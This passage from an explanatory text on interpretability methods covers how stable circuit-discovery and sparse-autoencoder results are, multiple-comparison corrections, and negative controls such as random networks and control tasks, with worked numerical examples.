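Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step equal weight even if the value barely moves in some steps and jumps in others. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by the distance the value moves in that step, a quantity known as conductance:

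$$\hat{S}_{\text{cond}}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(M_e^{k+1} - M_e^k\big)\cdot \nabla_{M_e} Y(x^k)$$

A counterexample in the proof shows why this matters. The output is the sum of two branches. Over three steps, branch A's value changes by 0.33, 1.00 and 0.33, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Branch B's value changes by 1.00 at each step, with a constant slope of 0.33.

| Branch | Actual change in output | EAP | EAP-IG | Conductance |
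|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Branch B matters more, but EAP and EAP-IG both rank A first because they assign it credit for a large movement that had no effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such branches correctly when the output is a simple sum of them. Real networks mix the branches again in later layers, which the proof doesn't cover.

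In the exact scores that Méloux and colleagues computed for GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Neither figure is alarming for a single edge, because 100 prompts would be enough to estimate its mean score to within about 10 per cent in the exact case, or 20 per cent if the standard deviation equalled the mean. The edge in the calculation above is much noisier, with a standard deviation of five times its mean. But averaging does not reduce errors like the 1.67 in the table, which would recur on every similar input.

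### From scores to circuits

Picking the top-scoring edges is as fragile as using the fixed cut-off described earlier. Suppose a researcher keeps the three edges with the highest average scores, and the top four are P at 0.90, Q at 0.60, R at 0.31 and T at 0.29. On a resampled dataset, R falls to 0.29 and T rises to 0.31. No score has moved by more than 0.02, but the circuit now contains T instead of R. A network with 30,000 edges may have many edges this close to the cut-off.

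The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The circuits in the example share two of four distinct edges, so their overlap is 0.5. Two 200-edge circuits that share 100 edges have 300 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 100/300, or about 0.33. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is at least 0.8. Two 200-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.8 would share about 178 edges.

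The index can't reach 1 when two circuits differ in size. If one has 10 edges and the other 28, it can't exceed 10/28, or 0.36, even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Two circuits also need very little overlap to exceed the chance level. Mahale gives the approximate overlap of two random circuits with $k$ edges each, drawn from a network with $N$ edges, as $k/(2N - k)$. For 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small this is 0.003, so an overlap of 0.33 is about a hundred times the chance level.

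### Testing thousands of edges

A researcher could instead keep every edge whose average score differs significantly from zero. But if they test 30,000 edges at the 5 per cent level and none has any effect, about 1,500 will pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each edge would need a p-value (the probability of a score at least this extreme if the edge had no effect) below 0.05/30,000, or about 0.0000017. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5 per cent. It raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors from zero to about 4.8. The edge with a mean of 0.10 is 2.0 standard errors from zero with 100 inputs and 6.3 with 1,000, so it would pass only with 1,000 inputs.

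The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the edges the researcher keeps, rather than the chance of having any. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, and then keeps the first $k$ edges. Take five edges with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, and $q$ = 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps three edges. Testing without a correction would keep four, and Bonferroni only one.

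Keeping 300 of 30,000 edges corresponds to a cut-off of 0.0005. On average, at most 15 edges would pass that cut-off by chance, or 5 per cent of the 300 kept. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, and edge scores from the same prompts may not meet that condition.

Neither correction screens out edges whose effects are real but trivial, and most edges in a trained network probably have some tiny effect. So the researcher still needs a minimum effect size, or a baseline such as the random networks in the dead salmon study.

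### How much published circuits vary

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Méloux and colleagues tested the stability of circuits for three tasks. These were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement (picking a verb form to match a singular or plural noun), and Greater-Than (completing phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year). They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the original and one further trained to follow instructions.

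They rebuilt the circuits, using EAP-IG, from 100 bootstrap datasets, from new datasets of the same kind, and from paraphrased prompts. These are the average overlaps between pairs of circuits:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
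| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Only GPT-2 small's agreement circuit reached 0.8 under the bootstrap, and it was the same in every resample. Méloux and colleagues infer that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust.

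The gap between the first two columns is odd, though, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size, so the two should give similar results. The circuits' errors also differ greatly. For the original Llama on the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, against 15 per cent for the circuits from new datasets. Perhaps the two experiments differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. The lowest bootstrap figures are therefore weak evidence that sampling alone makes circuits so unstable.

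Changing the settings had larger effects. On Greater-Than in Llama-Instruct, the researchers compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most typical of the seven. One configuration used the median of the scores instead of their sum, and patched from a changed prompt instead of using an average activation. Its circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the typical one. One of the two circuits had 10 edges and the other 28, so they must have shared just three. Yet they performed almost equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts.

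The circuits were still far from random. When the researchers varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the same task, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, and fewer than ten edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits.

In a single-author preprint, Mahale tried many more combinations, though only for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Of the 15,840 combinations of seven choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 per cent. Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement about whether the behaviour arises in early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. Using a single metric throughout would lower this to 59 per cent, while fixing the random sample of prompts would barely change it.

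These circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and circuits at those two extremes can't overlap by more than 0.001, so the 4 per cent partly reflects their sizes. Mahale found that comparing only circuits of equal size cuts the disagreement between statements to 27 per cent. Most of the variation in circuit size came from particular combinations of ablation method and changed prompt. A researcher who changes one setting at a time could miss these, so it is worth adding a few combined changes to the procedure.

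### Separating error from real differences

Some of this variation is error that a better estimate would remove, and some reflects real differences in how the network handles different inputs. Collecting more data would measure those differences more precisely but wouldn't remove them.

Wu and colleagues give evidence of both. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, so part of the instability came from the scoring rule. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful to the full model. Adding data can also help. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in vision models became steadily more stable as the dataset grew.

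Changing the prompt template, however, can change the circuit substantially. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The researchers also applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 12 percentage points, but with the circuit from the first prompt it favoured the wrong form by 22.

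This result and the fairly high overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases may both be right, though they seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts with quite different grammar.

Grouping the data can reveal such differences even for a single edge. Return to the edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and suppose that 500 of the 1,000 prompts use one template and 500 another. The edge averages 0.30 on the first template and −0.10 on the second. The variance then splits into two parts:

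$$0.50^2 = 0.25 = \underbrace{0.21}_{\text{within templates}} + \underbrace{0.04}_{\text{between templates}}$$

Each template's average is accurate to about ±0.04, so the edge clearly helps on one template and hurts on the other. The pooled interval, 0.069 to 0.131, is narrow but doesn't describe the edge's effect on either template.

For whole circuits, the researcher extracts several from each group and compares how much they overlap within groups and between groups. High overlap within groups and low overlap between them suggests that the groups differ. If both are low and about equal, most of the variation comes from the extraction itself.

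In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a task in which models copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They grouped the words by how common they were in the training data and extracted three circuits per group from each of five Pythia models, an open family of language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, circuits overlapped by 0.446 within groups and 0.430 between them. The confidence interval for this gap excludes zero in all five models, so word frequency affects which edges the method selects. But the gap is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs on the same group.

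They then tested whether the differing edges had different functions. They started with a core of edges common to all groups and added edges that appeared for only one group. Depending on the model, these additions improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the group they came from. Only 1 to 2 per cent of these group-specific edges recurred in all three extractions. The networks therefore seem to use much the same computation for common and rare words, and the method finds different parts of it each time.

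Mahale disputes that varying circuits are interchangeable. In the GPT-2 grid, two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Many of those circuits performed poorly, while Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. This difference in quality can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Mahale's agreement score stayed below 0.05 even among circuits of a size that reached about 95 per cent accuracy. The studies also used different tasks, so it remains unclear whether varying circuits are interchangeable.

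One response is to keep only the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy by keeping edges that most of their runs selected. *CIRCUS* (2026) compared 25 configurations and found that 625 edges, or 2.5 per cent, appeared in all of them. On average, these edges had about 70 times the influence of those that appeared in only one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar rule to vision models, keeping a component only if it appears often enough across many randomly reduced versions of the dataset. Such circuits are stable partly because the rule discards whatever varies, and a stable circuit can still be one of several equally good explanations.

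### Variation that comes from the metric

Scores for individual prompts can also vary because of how researchers define them. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric between the changed prompt and the original one. Suppose the full model's change is 0.50 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.55, so $U$ is 0.1. On another prompt the values are 0.01 and 0.06, and $U$ is 5. The circuit is off by 0.05 both times, but dividing by a tiny number makes the second error look fifty times worse. Wu and colleagues found values as high as 20 in real data, mostly on prompts where the full model's own change was close to zero.

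They recommend adding up the changes before dividing. In the example, this gives |1 − 0.61/0.51|, or about 0.2, while averaging the two separate scores gives 2.55. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a researcher who makes claims about individual prompts should also report the unnormalised errors.

### Dictionaries and neuron labels

Sparse autoencoders need the same checks, especially for random seeds. To compare two dictionaries, a researcher can match each entry in one with the most similar entry in the other and count the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a cut-off. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries depend on the seed, so finding an entry in one dictionary is poor evidence that the network uses that exact direction.

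Two dictionaries can contain different directions and still describe the same activations. For example, one run might find directions at 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, and another at 45 and 135 degrees. Every best match has a cosine of 0.71, so with a cut-off of 0.9 the runs would share no features. But both pairs span the same plane, so either can describe any point in it. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied can occupy recurring subspaces in roughly this way. Hu and colleagues cite the result as another case in which the higher-level description is more stable. A researcher could then claim that the network stores something in that plane, but not that a particular dictionary entry is the network's own unit.

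*CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits built from autoencoder features to construct steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Across two samples of examples, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few edges hardly changes it. Two samples are very few, but these results illustrate why a stability figure should measure the same object that the claim is about.

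The apparent meaning of a single neuron can also change with the dataset. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly seemed to share a clear theme within one dataset, but the top sentences from another dataset suggested a different theme. This can easily happen if a neuron responds to several things. A collection of film reviews might contain only one of them, and the strongest examples would then seem to show everything the neuron responds to. Bootstrapping the reviews would keep producing the same label, so the researcher has to repeat the labelling on a different kind of text.

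## Negative controls: running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. An analysis that was common at the time indicated that activity in parts of the salmon's brain tracked the task.

The analysis tested thousands of small cubes of the brain separately, and the researchers left out the correction for multiple comparisons. Applying it would have removed the finding. The demonstration was memorable because nobody could argue that the fish was thinking about the photographs.

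*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the complete analysis on a neural network that lacks the mechanism, to see whether the analysis still returns an explanation. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations passed the 5 per cent significance threshold, even though the network was untrained.

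A correction would probably remove those correlations too. The harder cases are effects that are large and repeatable but just as large in random networks. If a probe's true accuracy on a random network is 70 per cent, collecting more sentences only makes us more certain that the probe beats guessing. Other methods have the same problem. The position paper cites work in which researchers found circuits in random networks, and other work in which they matched random networks to algorithms the networks had never learned.

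### The test step by step

A null model is a system built to lack the mechanism in question, and the test compares the real network with many such systems:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new data, and compute it for the real network.
2. Choose a null model that lacks the mechanism but otherwise resembles the network. The usual choice is the same architecture with random weights.
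3. Make $B$ copies with different random draws and repeat the whole analysis on each, including any tuning or choice of layer.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real network, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the observed one}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a sentiment probe reaches 84 per cent accuracy on the real network, and 3 of 100 random copies reach 84 per cent or more. Then p = (1 + 3)/(100 + 1) = 0.040, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

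The formula adds 1 to both numbers because it counts the real network among the draws. If training made no difference to the score, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the $B + 1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(B + 1)$. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is significant only if every copy scores lower than the real network. A single tie raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

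These limits matter when a researcher tests many layers. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies to reach. The researcher can use less compute by taking the best layer of every network, real or random, and comparing those.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses shuffled labels as a negative control. For each feature in a dictionary, the researchers computed the difference between its average activations on two groups of inputs, and they took the largest difference as the score. The true grouping scored 31.55. They then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recomputed the score each time. The shuffled scores averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so p was 1/201, just under 0.005.

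The choice of score affected this result. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation is a common way to put features on the same scale, but here it gave random labels higher scores than the real ones because noise dominated the standard deviations.

A p-value also doesn't show how large the difference is. If the probe in the earlier example averages 79 per cent on random copies, training accounts for about 5 percentage points of its accuracy, not the 34 points by which it beats guessing.

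### What random networks preserve

The position paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

The first was the sentiment experiment described earlier, which used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on BERT easily beat guessing but did not significantly beat probes on random networks. Their advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, so BERT may well encode sentiment, but this test was too weak to confirm it.

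In the second experiment, the probes identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only layers where the probes significantly outperformed probes on random networks. Even there, they beat the random-network probes by much less than they beat always guessing the most common part of speech.

The third experiment repeated part of a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had looked for signs that language models represent the world. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the null networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. With the embeddings alone, the probe reached an R-squared of about 0.45, explaining 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the embeddings through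 random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the spread of the null scores. So the trained layers add spatial information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Random networks do so well because they still represent every word by its own consistent list of numbers, which the random layers only partly obscure. Nothing in a random network marks "wonderful" as positive, but the probe can learn from labelled examples that the numbers for "wonderful" tend to go with favourable reviews.

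A null result in this test therefore doesn't show that the trained network lacks the information or doesn't use it. The sentiment experiment shows only that probe accuracy on these reviews is poor evidence that BERT's layers computed the sentiment. The position paper suggests a contrasting task in which the answer can't be read linearly from the words. The restaurant and hotel sentences proposed earlier nearly meet that condition.

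### Heat maps and control tasks

Interpretability researchers used tests of this kind well before the comparison with the salmon. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones.

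Maps from plain gradients changed when the network's weights changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, hardly changed, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. They looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

For probes, the worry was that the classifier might be doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it fixed. "Dog" might always have tag 12 and "run" tag 3. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They then defined

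$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a large nonlinear probe gets 97 per cent of parts of speech and 92 per cent of the random tags right, while a linear probe gets 96 and 71 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 5 points for the nonlinear probe and 25 for the linear one. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but its result is better evidence about the network because it is much worse at learning arbitrary tags.

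Hewitt and Liang found that the choice of measure could change which layer looked best. In ELMo, a 2018 language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging, but probes on the second layer were considerably more selective.

A control task, which gives each word a random tag and keeps it fixed, is harder to beat than ordinary label shuffling. If the researcher shuffles tags separately for every occurrence of a word, there is nothing to learn, and any probe does no better than guessing on new data. With fixed tags, a probe can still succeed by recognising the word. But selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, mainly measures the probe's ability to memorise. Researchers need a comparison with random networks to test whether the information the probe uses comes from training.

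### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because so many of their dictionary entries seemed to have a clear meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this would also happen with networks that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of the same models:

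- all weights random, with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix as in the trained model;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh random numbers for every occurrence of a word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

They scored the dictionary entries automatically, using the AI model Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote a label for each entry in the usual way. It then saw passages with some words marked and judged, from the label alone, whether the marked words were the ones that activated the entry. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5.

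In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and all three random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent words scored near chance. This fits the explanation above for probes, since the method still worked on random layers but failed once the words had no consistent representation. Reconstruction measures followed a broadly similar pattern.

Heap and colleagues also show why random layers would leave so much structure in place. Suppose an activation $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix of weights $W$ gives

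$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is again a sum of a few directions. If the words in a text already have this sparse structure, a random layer largely passes it on, and an autoencoder can find it there. Toy experiments suggested that random networks may also create some apparent sparsity of their own. The researchers left open which effect matters more.

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each dictionary entry's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $i$. An entry that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed lower and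 did not rise in this way. High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction, though, because entropy was also high in the version with inconsistent words, where the entries had no meaning to find.

The result caused some alarm. Participants in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that the scoring was at fault. Random networks produce many entries that respond to a single word, and these are the easiest to describe because "activates on this word" is a nearly perfect description. One commenter pointed out that all three sample entries from the random models in the paper's appendix were single-word entries. Another recalled that Anthropic had run a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023. It had found many single-word entries in the random version, such as "span" and "file", but couldn't make sense of most of the others.

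Heap and colleagues report entropy results that support this reply, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Their own scores for random networks were relatively low in the smallest Pythia models, and they discuss earlier studies that found a clear gap between trained and random networks. Automatic scores had separated trained from random one-layer models, and autoencoders had extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, often has no single token that identifies it. The evidence therefore counts against treating the average score as a sign of learned computation, at least in larger language models, but it doesn't count against every entry in a dictionary.

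### Autoencoders with random parts

Running the method on a random network shows what it finds when the network has learned nothing, but not what the autoencoder's own training adds. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats randomised networks and randomised autoencoder parts as tests of different sources of apparent interpretability.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries per data point.

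When the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained around two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. In one case, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth, TopK, strictly limits the number of active entries for every data point, and it found 99.9 per cent of the true directions.

In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can reconstruct well and still miss most of the dictionary because the most common 8 per cent of directions here account for about 55 per cent of all activity.

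The artificial directions were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, while the other designs reconstructed the data well but matched the true features poorly. But TopK showed no similar advantage over random baselines on a real language model.

For the tests on real models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the dictionary directions were random and never changed. In the second, the directions started out random and could move during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training couldn't change which input patterns each entry responded to. They trained everything else as usual.

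In the paper's best-known figures, a restricted version scores 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained one, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing means changing one fact without disturbing others. For example, the researchers swap parts of the representation of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

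These figures don't all come from the same restricted version. The fuller results for layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds for one common design, are more mixed:

| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions, fixed | Random directions, limited movement | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with the best entry | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
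| Probing with the best five entries | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The version that nearly matches the trained autoencoder at probing does badly at editing, and the one that matches it at editing does worse at probing. The gap in editing may be larger than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would still score about 0.5 by failing completely on the chosen fact and succeeding completely on the others. Measured from that baseline, the gain from fixed random directions was only about a quarter of the gain from trained ones.

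Across two autoencoder designs, three layers in two models, and five kinds of restriction, the fully trained versions explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 for single-entry probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Three seeds per version may have been too few to detect real differences in some of the other comparisons. The word "match" in the paper's abstract is therefore too strong as a general description.

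The limited-movement version is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost at right angles to any particular feature $f$. The combination $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the restriction, yet its cosine similarity with $f$ is 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these dictionaries have practically no chance of containing an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for editing, which can combine many entries. When they tightened the restriction from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so a good part of the performance remains even when training can change the entries much less.

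Single-entry probing is the more convincing case. The dictionaries contained 73,728 entries, and the test uses the one that best separates the two classes. With so many entries, some random directions will align reasonably well with almost any common topic. Guessing scores 0.50 on this task, so fixed random directions achieved nearly 90 per cent of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. A score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features.

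Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design, using several seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure.

### Better measures or better autoencoders?

If trained autoencoders barely beat random ones on a measure, either the autoencoders have learned little or the measure is insensitive to what they have learned. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders, by checking how much scores vary when a test is repeated, whether they track the right answer on artificial data, and whether they distinguish different stages of training. Two of the tests failed several of these checks, and Chanin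 advises researchers to stop using them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case in which a trained dictionary did outperform a control. Makelov and colleagues used dictionary entries to steer GPT-2 small's behaviour on the indirect-object task, and fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. The review also reports that trained and restricted autoencoders all had editing scores near 0.5 in two of the three layers that Korznikov and colleagues studied. These similar scores may mean only that the test didn't work well in those layers.

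Comparisons with a control can also go wrong when the researcher measures the two dictionaries in different places. To find out how much an entry matters, researchers usually ablate it at the word where it is most active, but that word can differ between dictionaries. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights and forced the directions in two of them to stay near their random start. For any two of these dictionaries, only 13.9 per cent of entries were most active at the same word. Disagreement between dictionaries about individual entries made up 7.6 per cent of the variance in the measured effects, and this fell to about zero when Noël measured all six at the same words. The result of a comparison could even reverse depending on whether the effect was divided by the size of the intervention.

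A negative control that scores as well as the method being tested can still be useful. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method for detecting whether a model has been through supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example answers. The method compares the change in an autoencoder's features with ordinary variation between training runs. The signal was 15.9 standard deviations from that variation with a trained autoencoder and 16.4 with random directions. The researchers concluded that the result wasn't evidence about learned features, but that anyone using the detector could skip the compute-intensive step of training an autoencoder. They tried only one set of random directions, so the gap between the two scores could be different with another set.

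### Choosing a null model

Different null models remove different things, and beating one of them rules out only the explanation that it represents.

| Null model | Explanation it can rule out | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input words are enough | Running the whole analysis on new networks | Random weights on the wrong scale can make it too easy to beat |
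| Some blocks random | The remaining trained parts, such as the embeddings, are enough | Usually one new pass through the network per draw | Later trained blocks receive unfamiliar inputs and may fail for that reason |
| Shuffled labels | The probe is overfitting, or the search tried many features | Refitting on stored activations | Probes on random networks often beat it too |
| Rotated activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the network's own neurons | One matrix multiplication | It can't test a linear probe, which does equally well after rotation |
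| Partly trained checkpoints | The structure appears before the behaviour it supposedly explains | Little, if the developers saved them | The checkpoint may already contain part of the mechanism |

Most negative controls for a probe take little compute, but an autoencoder needs a new dictionary for every random network. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one processor, so training 100 would take 50 days. Researchers who can train only three or four can still report the size of the gap between the real network and the random ones, but they can't get a p-value below 0.05.

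Some null models are too easy to beat. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' settings, an autoencoder with fixed random directions explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing. Another way of drawing the random directions worked tolerably in the same setting. A researcher who had tried only the version that failed would have concluded that training made a huge difference. The scale of the random weights can also matter. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights on the trained model's scale resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training.

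The opposite mistake is to choose a null that still contains what the researcher is looking for. If a network learns to track sentiment in the first tenth of its training, a checkpoint from halfway through will score as well as the final model, and the comparison will make a real mechanism look like an artefact. The same can happen with scores measured relative to each network's own baseline. The review of superposition mentions a warning of this kind about a benchmark on which a random network's dictionary seemed to do well. The score was relative to the accuracy of probes on the same network, and the random network's probes were much less accurate to begin with.

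A result may far exceed its null and still leave the main question open. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of ablating a feature carries over to its closest match in a dictionary trained from another seed. Depending on the setting, 54, 230 or 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 pairs passed when the matches were shuffled. This is strong evidence that the matching matters. But both kinds of pair came from trained dictionaries, so, as the paper points out, the control doesn't isolate any effect of training them.

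The sentiment direction from layer 8 shows why a null model can't replace a threshold set in advance. Suppose the researcher makes 100 copies of the model with trained embeddings and random blocks, finds a sentiment direction in each using film reviews, and tests it on the 400 restaurant and hotel sentences. These directions mostly track emotional words, which suggest the wrong sentiment in the test sentences, so their accuracy ranges from 25 to 40 per cent. The real model's direction gets 48 per cent right, which beats all 100 copies and gives a p-value of 0.0099. But 48 per cent is no better than chance and far below the 80 per cent threshold for the decodability claim.

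## Known answers: running the method where the mechanism is understood

A method can correctly find nothing in random networks and still miss a mechanism in a trained one. Researchers therefore also need positive controls, in which they run the method on a system whose mechanism they already know. This shows how much of the real mechanism the method misses and how much it reports that isn't there.

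Suppose a researcher builds a network with 1,000 edges, 50 of which form a planted circuit. A circuit-finding method returns 80 edges, and 40 of them are correct. Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the planted circuit that the method found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{40}{80} = 0.50, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{40}{50} = 0.80$$

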